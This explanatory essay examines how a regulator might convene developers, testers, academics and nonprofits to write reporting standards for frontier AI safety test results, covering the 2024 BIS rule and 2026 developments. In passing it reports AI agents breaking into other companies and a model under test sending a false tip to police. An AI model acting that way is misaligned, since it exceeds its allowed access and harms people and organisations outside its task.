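# How a regulator could convene a process to set reporting standards for AI safety test results

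## What developers report about AI safety, and where the idea of a joint process came from

Frontier developers are the companies and laboratories that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They run safety tests, which are structured trials of what a model can do or tends to do, or of how well its safeguards work. A safety test might check whether a chatbot can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or whether a coding agent can break into a company network. Since 2023 governments have asked for the results, sometimes by law and sometimes by agreement, because developers know far more about their models than any official.

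Developers mostly choose their own AI safety tests, terms and report formats, so an official who reads reports from several companies often cannot tell whether two findings mean the same thing. One remedy is a reporting standard, an agreed text that defines the terms in a report, lists its fields and specifies how the reported work should be done. A regulator could get such a text by convening a multistakeholder process, in which developers, independent testers, academics, nonprofits and others write it together instead of commenting on a government draft. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggested this to the US Commerce Department in 2024, in response to a proposed rule that would have required developers to report every quarter.

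### What a safety test produces

A safety test produces a score or a judgement, which means little without an account of how the testers reached it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what that account would contain for biological risk. A developer would describe its methods, the size of the testing team, the skills of its members and whether outside experts took part. It would also describe any fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and any scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), since both can bring out abilities that an ordinary chat session misses. The findings would range from whether the model can say which agents are most hazardous and accessible to whether it can carry out the whole synthesis of a controlled agent. The developer would also report how much the model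 adds to what people can already do without AI.

Suppose two developers both report that their model gives a novice no real help with a biological weapon. One had three employees question the model for an afternoon. The other hired virologists, gave the model laboratory software and spent a month trying to get useful help from it. The second test is far better evidence, but a reader who sees only the conclusions can't tell which developer ran it.

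For *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a report on how the US government might get early warning of dangerous AI abilities, IAPS interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia. Some said that a test built for one company's model does not always carry over to another's. Many independently said that current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. IAPS gives no count, but calls this one of the more robust points of consensus it found. It expects vague definitions to lead companies worried about liability to report too much, which would overwhelm the people reading the reports. It also expects companies to withhold reports when they are unsure whether the law protects them for sharing the information. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, asked the public about AI accountability, and its *Standardize Evaluations As Appropriate*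 (2024) reports that commenters wanted standards to provide common criteria for evaluations.

Test results are only part of the safety-critical information a government might need. Safety-critical information is any information about an AI system that could change a decision about preventing serious harm. It includes information about incidents, in which a system caused harm or breached a defined limit, and near misses, in which it could have but did not (legal definitions of an incident vary). It also includes the state of a model's safeguards and the security of its weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy the model.

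### Who would read the reports

Kolt and colleagues sort this material into three categories, and the category decides who gets to read it.

*Development and deployment* covers how a developer builds its models and what people use them for, including architecture, computing power, training data, planned training runs and usage statistics. Only government would receive this information, since much of it is commercially sensitive. *Risks and harms* covers test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities such as deception or finding exploitable software flaws. *Mitigations* covers what the developer has done in response, from training techniques and monitoring to staff screening and internal audits, including occasions when the procedures failed. Information on risks, harms and mitigations would go to government, other developers and independent experts in universities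 and civil society.

Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which gives them a reason to join and stops the rest from free-riding. The independent experts would have a further job besides reading: advising government on what developers should report in the first place. That is already a small step towards writing the standard jointly. (Kolt and colleagues propose protections for confidentiality and against legal liability as well.)

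The scheme's designers admit that its categories can overlap. A technique for making a model behave is both a detail of how the developer built it and a mitigation, so it could belong to the category that only government sees or to the one that competitors see too. The designers decline to draw a precise line and instead offer worked examples for cybersecurity and biosecurity, but overlap remains even in the examples. In the cybersecurity list, known vulnerabilities in the software used for training go to government alone, while the results of vulnerability scans go to everyone, even though a scan is a way of producing a list of known vulnerabilities. Somebody would have to decide which category that list belongs in, and the developers, their rivals and the outside experts would each have a different stake in the decision.

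### Reporting rules, reporting standards and safety standards

A reporting rule is a legal duty or formal commitment that specifies who must report, to whom and when. A reporting standard specifies what goes into the report, and a safety standard specifies how safe the system has to be. In the case of the novice and the biological weapon, a reporting rule would require the developer to send its test results to an agency each quarter. A reporting standard would define who counts as a novice, how to describe the testers' efforts and which fields to fill in. A safety standard would define how much help is too much. A developer could comply with both the reporting rule and the reporting standard even if its model were dangerous.

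A reporting standard and a legal duty to report can exist separately. According to Brookings, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) built a reporting framework to go with an international code of conduct for AI developers. It ran a pilot in the summer of 2024 with feedback from industry, academia and civil society, and launched the framework in Paris in February 2025. Developers apply the code voluntarily, so the framework is a reporting standard with no legal duty behind it. At the same time, the United States had a duty to report with only a minimal standard.

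### What the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024

The reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. It required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order left the content and form of the reports to later policy. As Kolt and colleagues pointed out, it demanded "information, reports, or records" without specifying either.

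What came next was a rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release of 9 September, presented it as the follow-up to a pilot survey earlier that year. The full text appeared two days later in the Federal Register (2024), and the procedure went like this:

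- Four times a year, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to do the same.
- BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them.
- If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit. If BIS wanted something clarified, it would have seven.
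- A company with nothing new to declare would still have to say so for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing.

The questions would cover training plans and their security, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of "relevant AI red-team testing" (safety testing in which the testers play the adversary), including any measures taken in response. BIS could also ask about anything else bearing on safety, reliability or national security. The test results it wanted included those on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. BIS expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, since virtually every model then in use fell below the threshold, and it estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year.

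The proposed rule would only have required developers to report. *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), an account by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes it as a "mandatory reporting requirement". The rule would not have stopped a developer from releasing a model, whatever the tests had found. The press release said the information would be vital for ensuring that AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability", but BIS set no such standards.

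The BIS rule also did not set a standard for reporting test results. It was precise about computing power, even specifying that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. But it defined red-teaming only in general terms and did not say which tests were relevant, how hard testers had to push the model, or how a company should express its findings. BIS would specify the form and content of reports later, in instructions sent to each company after it had filed its first notice. The public could therefore comment on the duty to report but had no questionnaire to review. BIS welcomed comments on every aspect of the rule, but the topics it singled out were the schedule, data storage and the computing thresholds, not the contents of a report.

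There is a reasonable case for leaving the contents open. Encode, an advocacy group, praised the proposal because BIS could change its questions and thresholds as the technology moved, which would keep the rule from going out of date within two or three generations of models. A text that many parties have negotiated is harder to change than a questionnaire that one agency controls. But if the questions change, one year's results may not be comparable with the previous year's.

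### What IAPS asked for

IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* makes four recommendations. BIS should open a voluntary channel for reports from individual employees and third parties. It should be able to request reports outside the quarterly schedule to catch sudden breakthroughs. It should work out when and how to pass safety-critical information to other bodies, perhaps acting as a clearing house. Finally, it should "convene a multistakeholder process to develop and refine reporting standards."

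Inclusiveness is the theme of the whole response. IAPS says its comments focus on a larger role for third-party evaluators, civil society groups and other public bodies, all of whom the BIS proposal left out of a private exchange between agency and company. On speed, the summary discusses how fast a report reaches BIS. The response sets no deadline for the process itself and no method for settling disagreements, though the word "refine" suggests a text that participants would keep revising.

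*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which IAPS had published that June, gives a fuller argument for common standards. It argues that a common language would make reports less likely to omit something a decision-maker needs, and might save work for the people who write and read them. With agreed thresholds for escalation, company staff would also know what to report and when, and officials would know when to take a report higher up.

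The model IAPS had in mind comes from cybersecurity. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a scheme for sorting software flaws by what someone should do about them, and the US government's cybersecurity agency now uses it. An analyst rates a flaw on attributes such as its technical impact, how easily an attacker could automate its use and its potential effect on public well-being, and the ratings lead to a decision such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act". For an AI version, people would need to agree on the attributes, the possible ratings for each and the action that follows. The ratings need negotiating because, as IAPS points out, one person might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths, and another a thousand or more.

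IAPS wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to lead this work. It named some non-governmental alternatives, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Developers, government agencies, research organisations that test models and the UK's AI Safety Institute would take part or advise. By the autumn IAPS was making the request to BIS, whose rule was then open for comment.

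Of the two aims, agreeing on the fields of a report is easier, because it is largely a matter of deciding what a reader needs to know. To agree on the rating at which government must act, participants must agree on how much danger is tolerable, which is most of the work of writing a safety standard. IAPS acknowledged in a footnote that standardising the tests would be difficult in such a fast-moving field and that formulaic testing might even do harm. It suggested easier targets, such as a list of capabilities to test for or of the information a test report should provide. A joint process has the best chance of finishing that narrower job.

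### What other commenters asked for

The trade associations objected to the reporting burden instead. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asked for reports once or twice a year instead of four times, and for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports only. Both thought BIS had badly underestimated the work. Its estimate of 5,000 hours, spread over 15 companies, comes to 333 hours each, or about 83 hours per quarterly report. The Chamber said each report would involve the teams that run computing infrastructure, build models, test them, forecast demand and handle legal questions. That is plausible, but neither association gave its own estimate.

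CCIA asked BIS to develop its standard questionnaire through an open consultation, and to refine the reporting process "in close consultation with industry", especially the companies likely to fall under the rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the proposal was not specific enough for companies. It wanted BIS to supply the detail and then meet the companies and organisations the rule would cover to discuss how to put it into practice.

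The industry groups and IAPS agreed that BIS had left too much unspecified. CCIA even asked for a common method of measuring computing power, based on principles from the Frontier Model Forum. Such a method would itself be a small reporting standard. The industry groups and IAPS disagreed about who should draft the text. CCIA's plan would let nonprofits comment on the questionnaire, while the covered companies would advise BIS throughout. Under IAPS's plan, nonprofits would help write the text.

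They also disagreed about how often developers should report. Under the BIS timetable, a company could submit its answers in mid-May, discover a dangerous ability the next day, and not have to tell BIS until the July notice and the August answers, about three months later. Encode contrasted this delay with a news report that one leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model before release. In its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI, likewise asked for ad hoc reports on significant surprises and for a reporting frequency based on the typical length of a large training run. Annual reports would make the delay much longer. But if a shared template cut the hours each report takes, as IAPS hoped, developers might object less to reporting more often, and the two sides could trade a template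 for more frequent reports.

A few commenters pointed to a quicker option than convening a process, which was to use existing guidance. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, said the reporting requirements should refer to NIST's draft guidance on managing the misuse of such models. The Center for Data Innovation, in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), wanted BIS to align with the same draft, mainly because it assesses models by their capabilities, whereas BIS proposed to assess them by the computing power behind them. Using an existing text saves the months it takes to negotiate one, but it works only if the text covers what the regulator needs, and guidance on managing misuse does not provide a template for a test report.

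### What became of the rule

AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the BIS rule as a proposal, based on a copy from mid-November 2024. BIS had not finalized the rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. That order contained the instruction the rule was meant to carry out, and the proposal never took effect.

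Its legal basis was narrow even before that. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president gather information about the industries that support national defence. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warned in June 2024 that the government had used this power only for limited surveys of the defence industry, and that an indefinite programme of AI reporting might not survive a legal challenge. IAPS urged Congress to pass a reporting law instead. The joint process it proposed to BIS was never tried, so its merits have to be judged from processes elsewhere.

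Reporting duties, meanwhile, developed elsewhere. The table shows the situation in December 2026. New York has enacted its law, but its duties start only on 1 January 2027. The federal arrangements are voluntary and run through CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre at NIST that began as the US AI Safety Institute.

| Jurisdiction | Who reports | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
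| California (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | An office within the state's Department of Financial Services |
| United States, federal (voluntary) | Developers that have signed agreements with CAISSI | CAISSI |

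## Why a regulator would convene others, and which body could do it

The laws that require developers to report leave much of a report's content unspecified, so somebody still has to write a standard. Bringing in developers, testers, academics and nonprofits to help is slow. The regulator has to wait for them, mediate their disagreements and perhaps accept a text it would not have written itself. It could more easily write its own form, leave the standard to the companies, or hand the work to an established standards body such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization.

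### The argument for convening

The argument for a regulator to convene others has five premises. Reports are more useful when readers can compare them. Developers hold most of the expertise. If they choose the measures themselves, they have reasons to pick flattering ones. A regulator working alone knows too little to write a good standard. Outsiders notice what both developers and regulators omit.

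Most decisions about AI risk depend on comparisons. An official wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, or whether one company's safeguards are weaker than another's. Phoning each developer is a poor substitute for a reporting standard, even though there are very few frontier developers (BIS expected its 2024 rule to cover 15 companies at most). Phone calls only work while the same well-informed official is there to make them, and nobody else gets the answers. A reporting standard also doesn't need a common test, which developers could train their models for until a good score meant little. It can require a developer to describe who ran a test, for how long and with what tools, and leave the developer free to change the test.

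Developers know how they trained a model, which tools bring out its hidden abilities and which results surprised their own staff. Governments know less, but they are catching up. The UK's AI Security Institute has spent three years testing frontier models, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), and US national security agencies now have a classified test of hacking ability. Yet the institute did its testing in partnership with industry and plans to work out best practice with developers too. Officials can also fall behind. Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts of the EU AI Act did not address foundation models. They also point out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technologies and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. If AI regulators had similar rights, they would depend less on what developers chose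 to tell them, and this reason for involving developers would be weaker.

Developers have the expertise to write the standard, but their stake in the results is a reason not to leave it to them. A bad result can delay a release or harm a company's reputation, and Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Even without lying, a developer can stop testing once the result is reassuring, or report only the one measure on which its model looks harmless.

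Companies have, however, volunteered some embarrassing facts. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. That candour counts against any claim that companies hide whatever they can. But the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police, who criticised the delay, found out in early October. When reporting is voluntary, companies also decide when and how hard to look for incidents.

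A regulator could put a few plain fields, such as the number of testers and the hours they spent, on a form at once, because these hardly need negotiating. It could then convene people to argue about the rest, with that form in front of them. The most practical objection to the premise that the regulator knows too little to act alone is that it could issue a full form, see what comes back and correct it the following year, as tax authorities do. But somebody has to notice the mistakes. Companies will complain about questions that are costly or unclear, but they have little reason to mention a question that officials forgot to ask. Each correction also makes results somewhat harder to compare from year to year.

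There is good evidence that outsiders notice things, but less evidence that they would improve a standard. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the think tank GovAI, lists how the public learned of recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies. Some came to light through independent research, government evaluators or the breached companies, and others through the developers' own disclosures. Several jurisdictions already had reporting duties by then, so GovAI infers that those duties have important gaps. Outsiders also suggest new things to report. In October 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. BIS had not listed that topic in 2024.

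Outsiders could say all this in a public comment without joining the process, but officials would already have chosen the fields by then and could decline to change them.

One reason for the convener to be a regulator instead of, say, a university is that a regulator with legal powers can assure each company that its competitors will also report, which a university can't do. Kolt and colleagues explain that without this assurance, a company may refuse to expose itself by reporting.

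### Government on its own

The United States tried the do-it-alone approach in 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which led to voluntary tests of how well advanced models can hack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure:

- A small group of national security officials builds a classified way of measuring cyber abilities.
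- A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
- The government asks the developer for access to that model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The order does not publicly define a covered frontier model, and nobody has published criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

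In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a White House official said the government had finished the framework by its deadline. But the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would use them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It still had not released the text on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a coalition from the left and the right wanted it published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the big companies had read the rules, while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

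Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

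Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knows the exact hacking tasks can train a model to pass or fail them, and adversaries could learn from a published threshold what worries the US government. But that is no reason to hide the definitions, the fields of a report or the criteria for a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists is most concerned about error, because nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the standing to catch a mistake by the NSA. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, since these centres do not depend on developers' money. It concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

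Secrecy may be tolerable for a test, but a reporting standard has to be public, because developers can't follow a standard they haven't seen and California or the EU can't adopt it. The preview also suggests that a government acting "alone" still talks to companies, but privately and mostly with the largest ones.

The federal response to the autumn's incidents was similar. In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents at once and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, and this one had no reporting process at that point.

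At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing one. It also adopted its charter, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The next day, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents, including definitions. So the government again told developers to report before anyone had designed the reports, as BIS had proposed to do in 2024.

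### Industry on its own

The leading companies are planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which grew out of a proposal for a more official one. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body that would test the strongest models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his view that money for the proposed body would "likely mostly come from industry", because it would need first-class staff and a lot of computing power.

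Hassabis's model was FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers, and firms that deal with the public must join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after Amodei's call. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the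 body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order would have provided it but failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language account of the same reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

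The Authority's planned work overlaps with what IAPS wanted from a joint process. The Authority would write norms for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, certify outside auditors, and support third-party tests before release. According to 李, the working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. CAISSI already runs some, though some members of the group doubted it had the resources for the job. Nobody had set out what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

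An industry body has advantages. The companies can pay for it, they employ many of the people who understand the tests, and they are more likely to follow a standard they helped write. The founders also seem to want respected outsiders. 李 names Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as a possible leader and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as a possible scientific adviser, although the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. But advisers the founders choose do not represent anyone else, and the founders can replace them.

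Membership is a bigger problem. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be among the first companies the Authority would assess, but its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would also write the benchmarks that determine when a model counts as "frontier", so three companies could decide when the standards apply to their rivals. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over "who writes them" and who gets to participate.

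Other critics doubt self-regulation itself. Bill Gates said it was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the existing industry group, suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding an institution, whether or not it solves the problem. The comparison with FINRA is not very reassuring either, because the plan has no equivalent of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

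Cooperation among competitors also carries a legal risk, because antitrust law limits what they may agree to. The Straits Times reported that Amodei called on 12 September for a slowdown in AI development, and that Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call. If their companies agreed to slow down together, they would be restricting output, and agreements to restrict output are especially likely to violate antitrust law.

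An agreement on how to fill in a report is much easier to defend because it doesn't restrict anyone's output or fix prices. But the same people would still be meeting, and a standard that was expensive for small companies to meet could lead to a separate complaint.

A regulator that convenes the talks reduces this risk without removing it. US law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government, even for rules that would hurt a competitor, so developers who advise an agency on its own form are fairly safe. Private standard-setting is less safe. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused the steel makers antitrust immunity, even though many governments routinely wrote the association's code into law.

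### An established standards body

Good procedures make it harder for companies to outvote a competitor in a standards organisation. ISO and the US bodies accredited by the American National Standards Institute have published rules on who may take part, how committees handle objections and how to appeal a decision. A 2004 US statute also limits the antitrust damages a standards organisation can face if it has such procedures and tells the government about its work. The limit does not cover the companies on its committees.

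Standards bodies such as ISO are a poor place to start. An ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop. ISO's members are national standards bodies with one vote each, but a few companies and specialist testers in a few countries have much of the knowledge about frontier testing. Committee work is unpaid, so employers who can spare staff for years of meetings have an advantage over small nonprofits. A standards committee also can't require anyone to report, and it may not know which decisions an agency has to make using the reports.

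The UK's institute more sensibly proposes to develop best practice with developers and others first, and this could later inform formal technical standards. A regulator could do the same, giving a text to a standards body after people have used it for a while.

### Legal limits on a US convener

US law affects how a federal agency can convene outsiders, and three statutes matter most.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when an agency sets up or uses a group with outside members to get advice. The agency must write a charter, balance the membership, announce meetings in advance, normally hold them in public and make the papers available. It can close a session to protect classified material or trade secrets. The Act does not apply if officials ask participants only for their individual views, but then the group can't produce an agreed text, which is the reason for convening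 it. An agency can also host talks in which participants write a voluntary code for their own use, as NTIA has done on privacy. That route looks legally riskier if the agency plans from the start to adopt the text as its official form.

The balance and openness rules would do little harm to a multistakeholder process, which needs balance and openness anyway. They cause problems when participants want to discuss a dangerous test result frankly, or when the agency is in a hurry.

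Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies, even if answering is voluntary. There may be fewer than ten frontier developers, but the regulations presume that a questionnaire addressed to most of an industry reaches ten. The agency must normally invite comments for 60 days and then for another 30, so the comment periods alone take three months. Approval lasts for three years at most, and a substantial change to the questions needs fresh approval. A US regulator could therefore issue a form and correct it later, but each substantial correction would be slow.

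The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where suitable ones exist, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Under guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, such a body must be open, balance the interests involved, follow due process, allow appeals and seek consensus. An agency can still write its own standard, but it has to explain why.

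As a club of three companies, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would not meet the definition under the 1995 Act. But if it opened its membership, added appeals and published a reporting standard before any agency did, the Act would put officials under legal pressure to use its text. An agency that wants to shape the standard therefore has a reason to convene early.

These statutes bind federal agencies only. State bodies have open-meeting laws of their own, and the EU AI Office works under European rules.

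### Which body could convene

Kolt and colleagues set four criteria for a government body receiving safety-critical information. It should be able to protect secrets, understand that information, have the resources and legal authority to act, and be motivated to act impartially. They named NIST's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and BIS among the US candidates.

The tests need to be weighted differently for a convener. Information security matters less than it does for the body that stores the reports, because a reporting standard need not contain secrets. Independence matters more, because participants who think the chair favours one side have little reason to compromise. The table rates five bodies against the tests. The ratings are judgements based on each body's powers and its record up to December 2026.

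| Body | Information security | Technical competence | Governance capacity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Strong | Limited in AI testing | Can enforce rules, but its authority over AI reporting is uncertain | Under the commerce secretary |
| CAISSI | Good | High, but few resources | Cannot compel developers | In doubt since October 2026 |
| NTIA | Little need for it so far | Stronger in policy than in testing | Cannot compel developers, but has convened before | Under the commerce secretary |
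| California's Office of Emergency Services | Used to emergencies more than to AI secrets | Limited | Receives reports by law | Free of federal control, but answers to the governor |
| EU AI Office | Good, with legal duties of confidentiality | Growing | Strongest of the five | Part of the European Commission |

BIS routinely handles company secrets when it licenses exports, and it has investigators who can enforce a rule. But in its 2024 proposal, BIS was more confident about counting computer operations than about describing safety tests. Developers may also speak less freely in front of an agency that licenses advanced chips.

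CAISSI would be the obvious US choice for expertise, because it tests advanced models and belongs to the federal agency that specialises in measurement. But its independence looks much weaker than it did. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, both of whom the commerce secretary had invited to co-manage the centre six months earlier.

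ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, supports the same conclusion. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress started asking why. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

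Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because an invitation that carries the president's authority would probably get developers to attend, but nonprofits and academics would have reason to doubt that the chair was free to publish what the group agreed. The sources for the new arrangement are mostly anonymous, but the vacant directorship and the missing reports are not in dispute, and they alone would make CAISSI a weak convener.

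NTIA, by contrast, has run multistakeholder talks on mobile-app privacy and on the disclosure of software flaws, so it knows how to run this kind of process. It has no testing laboratory for frontier models and would have to borrow technical staff. It also has no power over the developers of those models, which may make it look less threatening as a host.

California has a law in force and doesn't need federal permission to act. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how the state carries out that law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to key definitions each year and to consider the views of industry, academics and the open-source community. But a state agency can't change the statute by reaching an agreement with these groups. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company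 that hosts AI models and code, California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. Even if a convened group defined every term in the report, a breach like that would still not have to be reported until legislators changed the law.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the same breach. The AI Office has the strongest legal position of the five bodies. The AI Act gives it the job of facilitating codes of practice, and it has already convened a large group to write one. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models and fine them. The AI Office is not neutral, because the Commission also promotes Europe's own AI industry. American developers may resist an EU standard that their own government had no part in, but they have to deal with the AI Office if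 they want to sell in Europe.

Britain shows that competence and money aren't enough. Its AI Security Institute is better funded than CAISSI and has long experience of testing, but says it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) says British regulation lacks, among other things, statutory powers for access to models, independent verification of safety claims and mandatory incident reporting.

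No US body passes all four tests, so a US process would probably have to divide the work. NTIA could run the meetings, NIST and CAISI could do the technical drafting, and BIS, or whichever agency Congress gave a reporting law to enforce, could receive the reports. Kolt and colleagues also expect that different agencies may suit different kinds of information. NTIA, NIST, CAISI and BIS all belong to the Commerce Department, so the commerce secretary could set this up quickly. The secretary could also shut it down or withhold its drafts, unless Congress required publication by law.

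## Who takes part and how the group decides

The agency that convenes the process has to decide how much say each participant gets. At the lowest level, people receive information and can read the drafts. Commenters send in their views on someone else's draft. Drafters propose and debate the wording. Deciders can approve the text or block it. IAPS wanted outsiders to help draft, but did not say who would decide.

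Thousands of people can read a draft and hundreds can comment on it, but probably a few dozen at most can write one. Thirteen experts led work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and over 1,000 people took part in its feedback workshops, according to Digital Watch's *Big tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Each invitation should specify the level of participation, because a nonprofit that expects to draft but is only asked to comment will reasonably feel used.

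### Eight interest categories

An interest category is a group of participants with similar stakes. A convener needs a list of these categories to check that no side dominates. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards developers, starts with producers, users and general interest. ANSI (2025) suggests adding others where they fit, such as testing laboratories, regulators and the directly affected public. For AI safety reports, eight categories cover most of the relevant knowledge. Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

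| Category | What it knows | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | How they trained and tested their models, and which results surprised them | Low costs, protection for trade secrets, few embarrassing comparisons |
| Small and open-weight developers | How to test on a small budget, and what people do with a model they can modify | Duties they can afford, and a form that suits models they no longer control |
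| Independent testers | How tests go wrong, and how much time and access a good one needs | Access to models, and more work, which developers often pay for |
| Academics | Measurement, statistics and fields such as virology | Methods others can repeat and data they can publish |
| Nonprofits | Harms that companies leave out, and how earlier promises turned out | Public disclosure and duties that are hard to evade |
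| Standards bodies | How to write definitions, handle objections and maintain a text | A text that fits their existing standards, and a role in looking after it |
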